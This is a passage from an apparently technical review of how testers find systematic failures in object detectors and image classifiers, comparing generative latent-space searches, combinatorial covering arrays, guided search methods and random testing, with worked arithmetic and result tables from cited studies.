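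1. StyleGAN generates an image, and the model under test processes it.
2. DETECT uses the model's gradients to estimate which channels affect its output most. It keeps the top 15 in each coarse or middle layer and the top 5 in each fine layer.
3. It changes one of these channels by a fixed amount, generates the image again and records the channel if the model's output score for the target class falls by more than 40%.
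4. A vision-language model compares the two images and judges whether the change concerns the task. For a classifier that looks for glasses, removing the glasses does and raising the eyebrows does not.
5. If the change has nothing to do with the task, DETECT reports a spurious feature, one that influences the model although it shouldn't.

Examining the channels that influence a classifier can reveal differences that don't appear in its accuracy score. Two glasses classifiers were right on 99.70% and 99.17% of test images, but 65% of the influential channels concerned glasses for the first and only 41% for the second. The second reacted more to face width and lighting, while the first reacted more to details such as eyebrows and clothing.

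The test of an object detector is less complete. DETECT examined YOLOv8 on generated pictures of cars, starting from 50 random images, and found that its confidence depended on colour saturation, contrast and a bronze tint, among other things. DETECT did not use the vision-language model here. Because the generator had learned only cars, DETECT assumed that no change could turn a car into something else and treated every influential feature as spurious. This is risky because YOLOv8 has a separate "truck" class, so a channel that makes a car look more like a pickup would lower the "car" score for a good reason. On a collection of car photographs, YOLOv8 was right in 97.63% of cases if "truck" counted as a correct answer, but in only 78.83% if it did not.

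DETECT doesn't need a list of causes, but it still makes several assumptions. Like other latent-space searches, it can reveal only causes that its generator can draw. The channels it changes must also control separate features. They score 0.75 on a measure of this separation, compared with 0.54 for the latent space that Mimicry uses, but the separation is still incomplete, so changing a frame may also alter the shadow beside it. DETECT also works much better with access to the network's internals. Without gradients, finding the sensitive channels took 140 seconds per image instead of about 6, and changing them lowered the model's output by only 0.06 on average instead of 0.58.

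### Searches that start without a list

Failures can be harder to describe when a search assumes less about their causes. With pixel noise, for example, a few hundred altered pixels correspond to nothing a person could describe. Gannamaneni and colleagues discuss two tools for classifiers, Spotlight and Domino, that have a similar problem. Both use a neural network's internal representation of images, instead of attributes, to find groups of images on which a classifier does badly. A person or another model then has to work out what the images in a group have in common, and Gannamaneni and colleagues consider this step prone to error.

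*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) is a partial exception. Its tool, AdaVision, starts from a broad phrase such as "a photo of a cyclist on the road" and retrieves matching photographs. People mark the ones on which the model fails, and the tool uses these failures to choose what to retrieve next. AdaVision was tested with six such phrases for object detection and six for classification. Once it had a few failures, it found more among 100 labelled photographs than retrieval by the phrase alone. The failures also formed coherent groups, which are much easier to name than scattered failures.

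Yet AdaVision relies on knowledge that others have supplied. The photographs must exist, the phrase must retrieve them, and the detector must tend to fail for the same reason on images that the tool treats as similar. If the tool compares photographs mainly by their subject, then after the detector misses a cyclist in front of an orange car, the tool will retrieve more cyclists, with cars of every colour behind them.

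Named attributes don't guarantee an explanation either, as the rule with three car models shows. Being able to change one recognisable thing and repeat the test helps most, and a search over named parameters allows this immediately. With AdaVision, a tester who notices orange cars behind several missed cyclists first has to add the car's colour to a simulator's parameters.

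## Testing every combination of listed attributes

If a simulator's parameters include attributes such as the car's colour, a tester could also try every combination instead of searching. Six attributes with ten values each make a million combinations. A generative model draws the same scene slightly differently each time, so a single failure may be due to an odd image. If the tester generates 16 images of each combination to account for this, the detector has to process 16 million images. A seventh attribute with ten values raises that to 160 million.

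Testing every combination gives the tester a failure rate for each one. A search reports only the failures it reached, so the tester doesn't learn how the detector would have done on untested combinations. The complete table of rates can also be used to score a search. If 40 combinations fail and a search finds 30 of them, it has found three-quarters. The rates are rough because each is measured on only 16 images. A combination that fails 10% of the time has a 19% chance of passing on all 16 (0.9¹⁶).

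Generating the images usually takes far longer than going through the combinations. *PRIME* (2023), which looks for failures of image classifiers, tags existing photographs and checks every combination of tags. This was fast enough that PRIME didn't need the faster greedy method it also describes. To save time, it skips combinations that appear in only a few photographs, but testing these rare combinations is the main reason to generate images.

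### SCROD: building a car to order

In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) generate images for any combination of listed attributes. Their pipeline, SCROD ("segment, control, rotate, outpaint, detect"), starts from a photograph of a car seen from the side.

1. A segmentation model cuts the car out of the photograph (4 seconds). Other photographs supply other types of car.
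2. ControlNet redraws the car in a chosen colour, following the edges of the original (20 seconds).
3. Zero-1-to-3, a diffusion model that predicts how an object looks from another side, turns the car by a chosen angle (2 seconds). Another model increases the resolution (19 seconds).
4. The program shrinks the car and moves it to its place in the image, which requires no model.
5. The program puts the car on a plain background, or a further model paints a scene around it from a text prompt (5 seconds).

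A single diffusion model could not do all this reliably. When prompted for a blue sports car at a certain angle on a grey background, Stable Diffusion got the angle wrong, cut off parts of the car or mixed up the two colours. Existing models also tended to enlarge the car while generating its surroundings, so Boreiko and colleagues trained their own model on 19,721 pictures.

An image that goes through every step takes 50 seconds, so 16 million of them would take one processor 25 years. Reusing each finished car in many scenes avoids repeating most of the earlier steps, but the last step would still take two and a half years for all the images.

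The first experiment varied the car's type, colour, angle and scale on plain backgrounds in 11 colours. For each combination, SCROD used 16 random seeds to draw the turned car. The table gives the share of images that each detector got wrong in some of the worst cases. Scale is the factor by which the program shrinks the image.

| Scene | YOLOv5n | FCOS | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
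| Black sports car on blue, −90°, all scales | 98% | 90% | 96% | 94% | 83% |
| Sports car on grey, −50°, scale 6, all car colours | 70% | 50% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| Yellow sports car on grey, 0°, scale 2 | 94% | 31% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Pink smart car, −90°, scale 2, all backgrounds | 100% | 100% | 55% | 19% | 38% |
| Sedan on blue, 0°, scale 6, all car colours | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all combinations | 59% | 30% | 17% | 27% | 7% |

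Faster R-CNN mistook the sports car on grey for an aeroplane every time, while YOLOv5x6 always recognised it. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the generator doesn't cause errors like this, because other detectors handle the same images. That argument is reasonable for this car and the sedan, but it doesn't work for the black sports car on blue, which all five detectors got wrong at least 83% of the time, most often as an aeroplane, a mouse, a kite or a giraffe. Those images may be poor. Boreiko and colleagues also conclude from the averages that the detectors cope well with synthetic images, which is hard to accept for YOLOv5n.

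### Errors that disappear after a turn of ten degrees

In the second experiment, SCROD generated realistic surroundings and varied their seed instead of the car's. FCOS labelled a purple SUV on a foggy beach as a bus in all 16 images when the image was 4.5 times smaller than the original, but recognised a car in 13 of 16 when it was 2 times smaller. It labelled a purple coupe in a foggy street as a suitcase in all 16 images at an angle of −80° and as a car in all 16 at −70°. Both FCOS and RetinaNet labelled an orange smart car on a rainy lawn as a truck or a bus in every image, and changing its colour to black corrected the error. Faster R-CNN made none of these mistakes.

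A coarse grid can easily miss such errors. Steps of 30° from −90° go to −60° and −30°, skipping −80° and −70°. Steps of 20° include −70°, but the coupe passes there. Steps of 10° find the suitcase error at −80°, but don't show whether the failure begins at −72° or −79°. Halving the step on six attributes multiplies the number of combinations by about 2⁶ = 64.

Boreiko and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate how small a change can remove an error, so we can't infer from them how narrow a typical failure is. A guided search would find the coupe's failure only by luck, unless FCOS's confidence in the car already fell as the angle approached −80°. Boreiko and colleagues still consider replacing brute force with more efficient search a promising next step.

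### BEV2EGO: two cars and billions of scenes

SCROD shows one car at a time, so it can't test what happens when one car hides another. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, by the same researchers, removes this limit with BEV2EGO. BEV2EGO starts from an overhead map of a crossroads with two cars. It calculates where each car appears in the camera's picture and which side of it is visible, since a car off to one side shows the camera a different side than a car straight ahead that is facing the same way. It then inserts cars made with SCROD and generates the street around them.

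BEV2EGO lists 19 angles, 5 types of car, 11 colours, 5 sizes, 7 image scales and 6 backgrounds, and a car can stand at about 12,400 positions. Even with only one car, this makes about 2.7 billion combinations. BEV2EGO therefore draws 1,200 two-car scenes at random instead of enumerating every combination, and generates nine images of each scene.

For each of a car's nine images, the program takes the detector's highest confidence in the class "car" among boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. The car's score is 1 minus the median of these nine values, so lower is better. If the median is 0.7, the score is 0.3, or 30%. The median keeps one or two badly drawn images from deciding the result. The table compares the average score with each detector's mean average precision on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

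| Detector | mAP on COCO at IoU 0.5 (higher is better) | Score on two-car scenes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x6 | 72.0 | 31.5 |
| RT-DETR-L | 70.6 | 17.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.4 | 11.2 |
| YOLOv8n | 52.4 | 43.2 |
| YOLOv5n | 45.2 | 49.5 |

YOLOv5x6 had the best result on COCO but did much worse than Faster R-CNN on the generated scenes. It may not have missed more cars, because the score also depends on confidence. A detector that finds every car with a confidence of 0.68 scores 32%, and one that finds them all with a confidence near 1 scores close to 0, although neither misses a car at a threshold of 0.5. Counting misses at each detector's usual threshold would show whether YOLOv5x6 missed more cars.

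The attributes also interact, so averaging results by colour alone would hide differences between types of car. Across ten models, two of them segmentation models, the hardest combination was a black sports car, with an average score of 39.8%. But black was one of the easier colours for an SUV, at 21.8%, against 28.9% for orange. White was the hardest colour for sedans, at 38.1%, against 20.5% for grey.

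A sample of this size is large enough to test pairs of attributes. The 1,200 scenes contain 2,400 cars, so each of the 55 combinations of type and colour occurs about 44 times. But the sample is far too small to test for errors like the coupe's, because type, colour, background, scale and angle together have 43,890 combinations, most of which never occur in it.

### Covering every pair with a few tests

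Random scenes cover all the pairs only because there are so many scenes. A covering array is the small set of tests that combinatorial testing uses to do this on purpose, and its strength is *t*, the number of attributes it combines. Take four attributes with three values each, which have 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Nine tests are enough to include every pair:

| Test | Vehicle | Colour | Background | Weather |
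|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sedan | White | Forest | Clear |
| 2 | Sedan | Blue | City | Fog |
| 3 | Sedan | Black | Beach | Rain |
| 4 | Van | White | City | Rain |
| 5 | Van | Blue | Beach | Clear |
| 6 | Van | Black | Forest | Fog |
| 7 | Lorry | White | Beach | Fog |
| 8 | Lorry | Blue | Forest | Rain |
| 9 | Lorry | Black | City | Clear |

A detector that misses every white vehicle in fog will fail test 7, but one that misses only white vans in fog passes all nine tests. Any three of these attributes have 27 combinations of values, and the nine tests cover only nine of them, so a failure that requires one particular combination of three values has a one-in-three chance of being tested.

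The number of tests saved by covering every pair of values, rather than every combination, grows quickly with the number of attributes. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) describes a street scene with 16 parameters, including the models and colours of five cars, a pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and fog. These parameters have 31.25 billion combinations of values but only 2,562 pairs, and a set of 47 tests includes every pair.

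Arif and colleagues say that combinatorial testing assumes most failures depend on only a few factors at once. This assumption is well supported for ordinary software. Tuncali and colleagues cite studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of failures. It is less clear whether the assumption also holds for detectors.

In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) give one example of a failure that depends on several attributes. They changed only the type of a car, its colour and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers, and kept all positions the same.

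| Type of car | Colour of car and trousers | Car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Blue | Detected | Detected |
| First | White | Missed | Detected |
| Second | White | Detected | Missed |

Because the car and the trousers changed colour together, these images don't show which of the two mattered, or whether both did. They don't show that the detector misses white cars in general, since it found the second one, or that it misses people in white trousers. An array of pairs will include the failure if the car's type and colour alone explain the missed car, but if the trousers also matter, only an array of strength 3 is certain to include it.

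Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, used an array of strength 3 to test classifiers on generated pictures of minivans. The array contained 1,230 of the 18,720 possible combinations of five attributes (viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background). They generated 16 images for each combination in the array because, in an earlier experiment with planted errors, 16 images were enough to rank the faulty combination at or near the top.

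One of the worst combinations was a small orange minivan seen from behind in a snowy forest. One classifier labelled 300 of 1,000 such images as snowploughs, although changing any single attribute of an ordinary minivan picture had caused no errors. A greedy search that fixes one attribute at a time might therefore never find this combination. The confusion is understandable because snowploughs are often orange, work in snow and look much like vans from behind. Metzen and colleagues calculated that at least three attributes are needed to explain most of the variation in how strongly classifiers favoured "snowplough".

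Another classifier, ConvNeXt-B, made the mistake in only 1% of generated images, which suggests that the images do show minivans. But on 16 matching photographs from the internet, it was wrong six times, almost as often as the two weaker classifiers, which were wrong eight times. The comparison is rough with so few photographs, but a low error rate on generated images clearly didn't guarantee good results on real ones.

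Testers have also built covering arrays from neuron activity, the labels of objects in composite pictures and regions of a generator's latent space, according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). With latent-space regions, a tester can guarantee that every pair occurs but may not be able to say what a pair means.

### Why a covering array misstates the failure rate

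In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) argue against reporting the share of failed tests in a covering array as a detector's failure rate. They base this on an experiment with CenterNet, a detector trained on COCO. They sorted COCO photographs by four kinds of content (people, vehicles, outdoor objects and accessories) and assembled test sets that contained every combination of two, three or four values. They then compared the results with those from random samples of the same size.

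The test set resembled the data as a whole less as the combinatorial condition became stricter. Wiesbrock and Großmann conclude that combinatorial testing of strength *N*, which they call *N*-wise testing, will never reproduce the quality figures that a developer reports.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose 99% of street scenes are ordinary and the detector fails on 1% of them, while the other 1% are unusual and it fails on half. Its overall failure rate is

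0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50% = 1.49%.

A test set with equal numbers of both gives 25.5%. The objection is therefore correct about estimating quality, but it hardly applies to using covering arrays to find failures, which gives rare scenes extra weight on purpose.

Wiesbrock and Großmann propose weighting each combination by how often it occurs. They tried this on a network that classifies attributes of pedestrians, with a reported accuracy of about 95.5%. A test set that treated all combinations equally gave a clearly different figure. The result was much closer to 95.5% when they selected images according to how common each attribute is, and closer still when they accounted for dependencies between attributes, such as age and height. They drew the test images from the network's training data, so the experiment shows that the weighting can recover a known figure but doesn't measure how well the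 network classifies new people.

Exhaustive testing suits this approach because it gives a failure rate for every combination, and the tester can reweight those rates when the detector moves to a different city or climate. A covering array leaves most combinations without a rate. But estimating rates precisely takes many tests. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that checking a claimed failure rate of 5% to within half a percentage point takes at least 9,326 tests of a single combination. Sixteen images are enough to reveal that the detector always mistakes a coupe for a suitcase, but too few to establish that such mistakes are rare.

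### Search compared with combinatorial testing

Combinatorial testing fixes all its tests in advance, while a search can use earlier results to choose new ones. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the approaches on two prototypes of an emergency braking system, each with an object detection module and a brake controller. All methods used the same list of parameters, which came from the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP and allowed for up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. They also ran similar numbers of tests, because simulating a scene takes much more computation than generating one.

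At strength 3, combinatorial testing found every type of fault listed in the study. The genetic algorithm and random testing did not find them all in every experiment. Combinatorial testing also covered the most combinations of values, as expected from its design.

Counting types of fault favours a method that spreads its tests out, because a search that finds the same kind of crash 50 times is credited with only one type. A tester who wants the most dangerous version of one crash would choose a different measure. The study also judged whole braking systems, so the brake controller rather than the detector might have caused a crash. Klück and colleagues consider the two methods complementary. They suggest combinatorial testing for the final assessment of a mature system and search for finding failures quickly during development. Early prototypes may fail so often that random tests are enough.

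Klück and colleagues review earlier studies of ordinary software, which also don't show that one method is better in general. In one, genetic algorithms were competitive only when covering pairs in programs with few constraints. In another, search did better on large families of software products, which the existing combinatorial tools could not handle.

The methods can also be combined. In their 2018 study, Tuncali and colleagues ran the 47 tests of their covering array with the detector SqueezeDet controlling a simulated car. For the most promising tests, they then kept the colours, car models and fog fixed and searched over positions and walking speed. They used simulated annealing, a variant of hill climbing that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local optimum. They were looking for borderline cases, in which the car barely hits or barely misses something.

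In 20 trials of 200 simulations each, this combination came closer to the borderline on average than the covering array followed by random tests, which did better than random tests alone. In one test from the array, SqueezeDet failed to detect a white car ahead, but the simulated car steered around it. The search then changed only the continuous parameters, and the same detection failure led to a rear-end collision.

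### How many known failures would a search find?

None of these comparisons shows how many failures a search misses, because nobody knew the total. To find it, a tester would have to enumerate the whole space. No published study appears to have run both a guided search and a complete enumeration on the same object detector and reported the share of known failures that the search found. Isaku and colleagues, for example, compared PROBE only with random search. *TESTNAV* had a complete reference of 1,296 combinations, but it tested an image classifier and searched for the Pareto front rather than all failures.

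The closest equivalent, *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), tests models that answer questions about pictures. It changes the pictures in five ways (such as blur and noise) and the questions in five ways (such as typing errors), each at four strengths. This gives 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 400 combined changes for each of 1,500 questions, and *M³-Test* runs all of them on four models.

Wan and Wang then looked at questions that a model answered correctly in the original and after each of the 40 single changes. The two Qwen models still answered between 26% and 29% of these questions incorrectly under at least one combined change. On average, an affected question failed in fewer than ten of the 400 combinations. Because they had stored the complete results, Wan and Wang could calculate how many affected questions a tester would have found with only 25 combined tests per question.

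| How the tester chooses the 25 tests | Affected questions found |
|---|---|
| Order learned from complete results on other models | About 80% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Covering array of all pairs | 53–57% |

The covering array found more than half of the affected questions with a sixteenth of the tests in the complete library. It did worse than starting with the strongest changes, probably because many of its tests use mild ones. But the strongest changes can't safely replace the rest, since 11–14% of the questions that passed all 25 of them failed elsewhere in the library. The learned order did best, but it isn't a guided search. It requires complete results from other models and doesn't change in response to the answers of the model under test.

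Some evidence suggests that guided searches miss many failing inputs. Sorokin (2024) argues that algorithms that search for a Pareto front are unsuited to covering all failing inputs. On a valet parking system and a handwritten-digit classifier, NSGA-II and a swarm-based method covered the failures no better than random testing.

A similar experiment on a detector would be feasible. For a single centred car, BEV2EGO's lists of types, colours, backgrounds, scales and angles give 43,890 combinations, or about 700,000 images at 16 per combination. If painting the surroundings took 5 seconds per image, as it does in SCROD, one processor would need about 41 days and 20 processors about two days. After running the detector on all the images, a tester could replay any search by looking up the stored results, and could repeat it from hundreds of random starts with very little computation. The same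 images could also be used to test other detectors.

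## Whether guided search finds more than random testing

Testers seldom have a complete list of a detector's failures, so they usually judge a search by comparing it with random testing. They can use a short formula to predict how well random testing will do.

### What random testing costs

Suppose a share *p* of the search space fails. One random test then passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

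1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To raise this chance to 95%, a tester needs about 3/*p* tests. Whether that is affordable depends on how long a test takes.

| Failing share *p* | Tests for a 95% chance | Time at 0.1 seconds per test | Time at 2 minutes per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 30 seconds | 10 hours |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 5 minutes | 4 days |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 50 minutes | 6 weeks |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 8 hours | 14 months |

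The formula doesn't include the number of parameters. A failure that occurs only when fog and distance are both in the top tenth of their ranges fills 1% of the space, whether the scene has 3 parameters or 14. Adding parameters makes random testing harder only when the failure depends on them too.

Random testing can also bound the failure rate when it finds no failures. If 3,000 random tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the space fails. A guided search that finds no failures doesn't provide such a bound.

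### When guidance should pay

The more often random tests fail, the less a guided search can add. If half of all random tests fail, even a perfect search can only double the number of failures found. In general, if a fraction *p* of random tests fail, a search can find at most 1/*p* times as many failures with the same number of tests, so it can help most when failures are rare. But if a guided test takes *k* times as long as a random one, the search finds failures faster only when the fraction of guided tests that fail is greater than *k* times *p*.

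Guided search has an advantage on rare failures only if its score rises or falls as tests get closer to them. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian only within 1% of the range of each of three parameters: distance, fog and sun height. This region fills a millionth of the space, so random testing needs about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of hitting it. If the detector's confidence falls steadily towards the region from everywhere, and each parameter affects confidence separately, a search can narrow down one parameter at a time and needs only a few dozen tests.

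If confidence starts to fall only inside a larger region that covers 10% of each range, the search first has to reach that region by chance. The region fills a thousandth of the space, so reaching it takes about 3,000 tests, followed by a few dozen guided ones. If confidence stays level up to the edge of the failing region, the search needs millions of tests, as random testing does.

### Faces that commercial detectors miss

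*Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* (2018) reports a clear advantage for guided search on face detectors, which are object detectors with a single class. The researchers rendered a person in a simulated room and varied six parameters: skin type, wrinkles, vertical and sideways head rotation, and how far the mouth was open and the eyes were closed. They sent the images to face detection services from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++.

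They compared random sampling with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process to choose the next test, as in the method Dreossi and colleagues proposed. The score was 1 for a missed face and 0 for a detected one. After 800 samples, Bayesian optimisation had found 724 misses, 44% more than the 503 found by random sampling. The gain was largest, at over 500%, for IBM's detector, which missed the fewest faces. This is what we would expect from the limit of 1/*p*. If the 800 samples are the total for all four services, 63% of the random samples were misses, and a perfect search could have found only 59% more.

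Many of these misses are probably not errors. The head could turn up to 145 degrees to either side, and beyond 90 degrees the face points away from the camera, which happens in 38% of uniformly sampled images. A detector that reports no face on the back of a head is right, but the score counts this as a miss and rewards the search for turning the head away. The gain in genuine failures may therefore be well below 44%.

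The score is also only pass or fail, so the search has no slope to follow. It can only use the Gaussian process to learn where misses have occurred and test nearby. This works when misses are common and close together, but it gives little help in finding the first one.

The researchers expect guided search to have a much larger advantage with more parameters because, they argue, the number of random samples needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A grid does grow this way, but random sampling does so only if the share of parameter combinations that cause failures shrinks as parameters are added, which the study didn't test.

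### Key-points on a driver's face

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search*, report an even larger difference. They tested a network that locates 27 points on a driver's face, such as the corners of the mouth, so that a car can detect where the driver is looking. Like an object detector, the network has to find several things in one image. The search varied three angles of the head, each between −30 and 30 degrees, and chose among ten 3D face models.

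A point counted as severely mispredicted if its error was at least 5% of the height or width of the face, whichever was larger. The network's average error on ordinary test images was only 1.8%, but an average over all points can hide severe errors, so Ul Haq and colleagues gave each point its own objective. NSGA-II works poorly with more than three objectives, so they used MOSA, a related algorithm designed for many objectives. MOSA concentrates on points that no image has yet made the network mispredict and keeps the best image for each point in an archive.

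Each method ran 20 times for two hours. The many-objective searches caused severe errors on more than 93% of the points on average, compared with 41% for random search. Every MOSA run did better than every random run.

However, the two methods kept their results differently. At each step, the random search generated a set of 27 images, one for each objective, and it kept only the best set. At about 6 seconds per image, a two-hour run has time for about 1,200 images, but only 27 of them counted towards the random search's result. If the network mispredicts a certain point in 2% of random images, a set of 27 has a 42% chance (1 − 0.98²⁷) of including such an error, while a set of 1,200 is practically certain to include one. Random search with an archive might have come much closer to 93%.

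Many of the errors were also unavoidable, for instance because a shadow hid the point. In one case, Ul Haq and colleagues moved only the lamp, which confirmed that the shadow was the cause. They warn against reading the 93% as a failure rate. The searches were still useful to the company because the results led its engineers to add more varied faces to the training data and correct misplaced labels in the simulator.

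A tester could use the same approach on a detector, with one objective for each class of object or each kind of error. Once the search had found a missed cyclist, it would stop testing for those and move on to missed dogs.

### Replaying searches on a complete table

The comparison is easier to interpret when the researchers know every result beforehand. Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues did this in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024) for a classifier that decides whether a picture contains a dog. They listed 1,032 combinations of weather, place, time of day, colour and viewpoint, generated 50 images of each and stored the classifier's accuracy on each combination. This took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. They could then replay each method from ten random starts by looking up the stored results.

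Bayesian optimisation found all 103 of the worst combinations after testing about 300 of the 1,032 according to one passage, or about 40% of them according to another. With the same number of tests, random selection would on average have found only 30% to 40% of the worst combinations. A genetic algorithm came second, and combinatorial testing was not much better than random selection.

The search did so well because the attributes' effects on accuracy roughly added up. Its predictor summed a separate contribution for each attribute, such as night or green fur, and did about as well as models that can represent interactions. Le Coz and colleagues concede that such a search might miss a combination that is difficult because of how its attributes interact. The orange minivan that a classifier mistook for a snowplough could easily be one, since that failure needed at least three attributes together.

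Some combinations may also be difficult because of how the generator renders them. For example, nearly all its pictures of a green dog seen from the front on a rainy night in the mountains looked like cartoons.

Guidance has helped with very small budgets too. *Where World Models Break* (2026) tests world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. With 64 tests chosen from 12,016 candidates, random search reached a set level of error in 10.9% of runs. A Gaussian process search reached it in 40.6%, and the paper's own method in 54.7%. By the formula for random testing, the 10.9% figure implies that about 0.18% of candidates reach that level of error. Random search would therefore have needed about 290 tests to match the Gaussian process and 440 to match the new method.

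### Many failures in one part of the space

A search can find more failures than random testing and still reveal less about where the system fails. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) gives a geometric reason to expect this of algorithms such as NSGA-II.

They assume that the search has several objectives and that the failing scores fill a region with as many dimensions as there are objectives. Suppose the objectives are the distance between a car and a pedestrian and the speed of the car, and a test fails if the car is both too close and too fast. On a graph of the two scores, the failures fill an area. The Pareto front is only a curve along the edge of that area, because for any scene in the interior, there is a scene on the edge where the car is both closer to the pedestrian and faster. A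 search that converges on the front therefore ends up with a thin slice of the failing scenes.

The argument concerns where the search ends, but a tester can also keep the failures it finds on the way. Sorokin and colleagues allowed for this in their experiments by counting every failure from all generations. They tested a valet parking system, varying the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts to walk. To approximate the failing region, they simulated a grid of 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 scenes. They then measured how well each method's failures covered that region:

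coverage distance = average, over all failing grid scenes, of the distance to the nearest failure the method found.

A lower coverage distance is better. With one parameter and failing grid scenes at 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, a method that finds fifty failures at 0.1 and 0.2 has a coverage distance of (0 + 0 + 0.6 + 0.7)/4 = 0.325. A method that finds only two failures, at 0.2 and 0.8, has a coverage distance of (0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0.1)/4 = 0.05.

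Each method ran ten times, with 2,000 simulations per run. The researchers used three definitions of failure, from loose to strict. The table gives failure counts from a single run under the loosest and strictest definitions.

| Result | Loosest definition | Strictest definition |
|---|---|---|
| Failing share of the grid | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Failures found by NSGA-II | 429 | 111 |
| Failures found by random testing | 89 | 10 |
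| Coverage distance, NSGA-II | 0.231 | 0.438 |
| Coverage distance, NSGA-II with added diversity | 0.153 | 0.313 |
| Coverage distance, random testing | 0.073 | 0.272 |

NSGA-II found many more failures, but they were close together. The version with added diversity rewards scenes that differ from earlier ones and replaces some of the weakest candidates with random scenes. Over both systems and all three definitions, this closed about half of the coverage gap between NSGA-II and random testing. On the other system, a classifier of handwritten digits, random testing covered the failures better under all three definitions. Failures were not rare there, since 18% to 27% of the reference inputs failed.

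NSGA-II found its first parking failure sooner than random testing did. Under the strictest definition of failure, it needed 3.4 iterations on average, while random testing needed 10. Under the loosest, NSGA-II needed 1.5 and random testing 5. That last figure is oddly high, because if an iteration is 40 simulations for both methods, random testing should have found a failure within two iterations about 95% of the time.

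### How far the coverage result applies to detectors

The geometric argument does not always hold for a detector. If the detector draws no box of the right class around the only pedestrian in a scene, the mean confidence and the mean IoU are both zero, whatever caused the miss. All such scenes tie, so none dominates another and the Pareto front is no longer a thin slice of them. NSGA-II still does nothing to spread its tests over these scenes, because its crowding distance compares scores, not scenes. An objective that keeps the change small, like the one in PROBE, also breaks the ties, and the argument then holds again.

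These experiments apply only partly to object detectors. The parking system contains a detector that uses laser measurements, but the oracle checked the car's distance and speed, and none of the search parameters changed how the pedestrian looked. The search also had only three parameters, so 2,000 random tests covered the space about as densely as a grid with 12 or 13 values per parameter. With the 14 parameters that Dreossi and colleagues used, 2,000 tests are too few to cover every combination of even two values per parameter, so random testing would also leave large gaps.

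Random testing's advantage in coverage also shrank as failures became rarer. Its coverage distance was about a third of NSGA-II's under the loosest definition of failure but over 60% of it under the strictest, where the difference could be due to chance. If only one scene in 10,000 failed, 2,000 random tests would find no failures in 82% of runs.

The clustering is a concern for detectors. If 429 missed pedestrians all come from nearly the same scene, they may have a single cause. The search on dog pictures avoided this problem because it never tested the same combination twice. A search over continuous parameters can keep testing slight variations of one scene indefinitely.

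### When guidance costs more than it saves

Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, found that random testing took less computation than guided search. They tested classifiers of handwritten digits and of clothing, using a conditional variational autoencoder to turn latent vectors and labels into images. The search used particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidates through the latent space and draws each towards the best positions found so far. It looked for images on which the classifier was uncertain, with an added term to keep the vectors near the centre of the latent space. Random testing drew vectors from the usual distribution.

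Each method ran until it had 1,000 failures. People then threw out the images that were unrecognisable or had the wrong label.

| Result | Digits, search | Digits, random | Clothing, search | Clothing, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,324 | 300,256 | 3,617 | 12,128 |
| Time | 17 min 50 s | 5 min 42 s | 23 min 13 s | 6 min 57 s |
| Valid failures | 310 | 663 | 542 | 687 |
| Time per valid failure | 3.5 s | 0.5 s | 2.6 s | 0.6 s |

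The search generated far fewer images than random testing but took more than three times as long, mainly because it ran the classifier repeatedly to measure its uncertainty. It also produced more invalid images. Checking by hand took 1.7 seconds per digit, or about 28 minutes for 1,000, which is longer than either method ran. With this time included, finding a valid digit failure took 8.9 seconds with the search and 3.1 seconds with random testing, so the search took three times as long per failure, down from seven.

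A detector already outputs its confidence on a labelled object, so the fitness function takes almost no extra computation. Images for a detector take longer to generate than digits, however. Random testing generated and classified a digit in about a thousandth of a second, whereas the simulator that Ul Haq and colleagues used takes 6 seconds per face. At that speed, 300,256 random images would take about three weeks.

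The count of 3,324 images seems to include only the finished ones, but a swarm has to generate an image at every position it scores. The search would therefore probably need more than the five and a half hours or so that 3,324 images take, and the study doesn't show which method would be faster with a slow simulator. For a detector, a search for low confidence can produce invalid images too.

### Rarer failures, larger gains

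The table lists these comparisons, along with MARTENS and ISU-Test, by the share of random tests that failed. Readers can use it to check whether guidance helps more when failures are rare.

| System and definition of failure | Random tests that fail | Guided tests that fail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suction robot (MARTENS) | 49% | 73% | 1.5 |
| Car interior, any wrong answer (ISU-Test on Gemini-2.5-Flash) | 38% | 60% | 1.6 |
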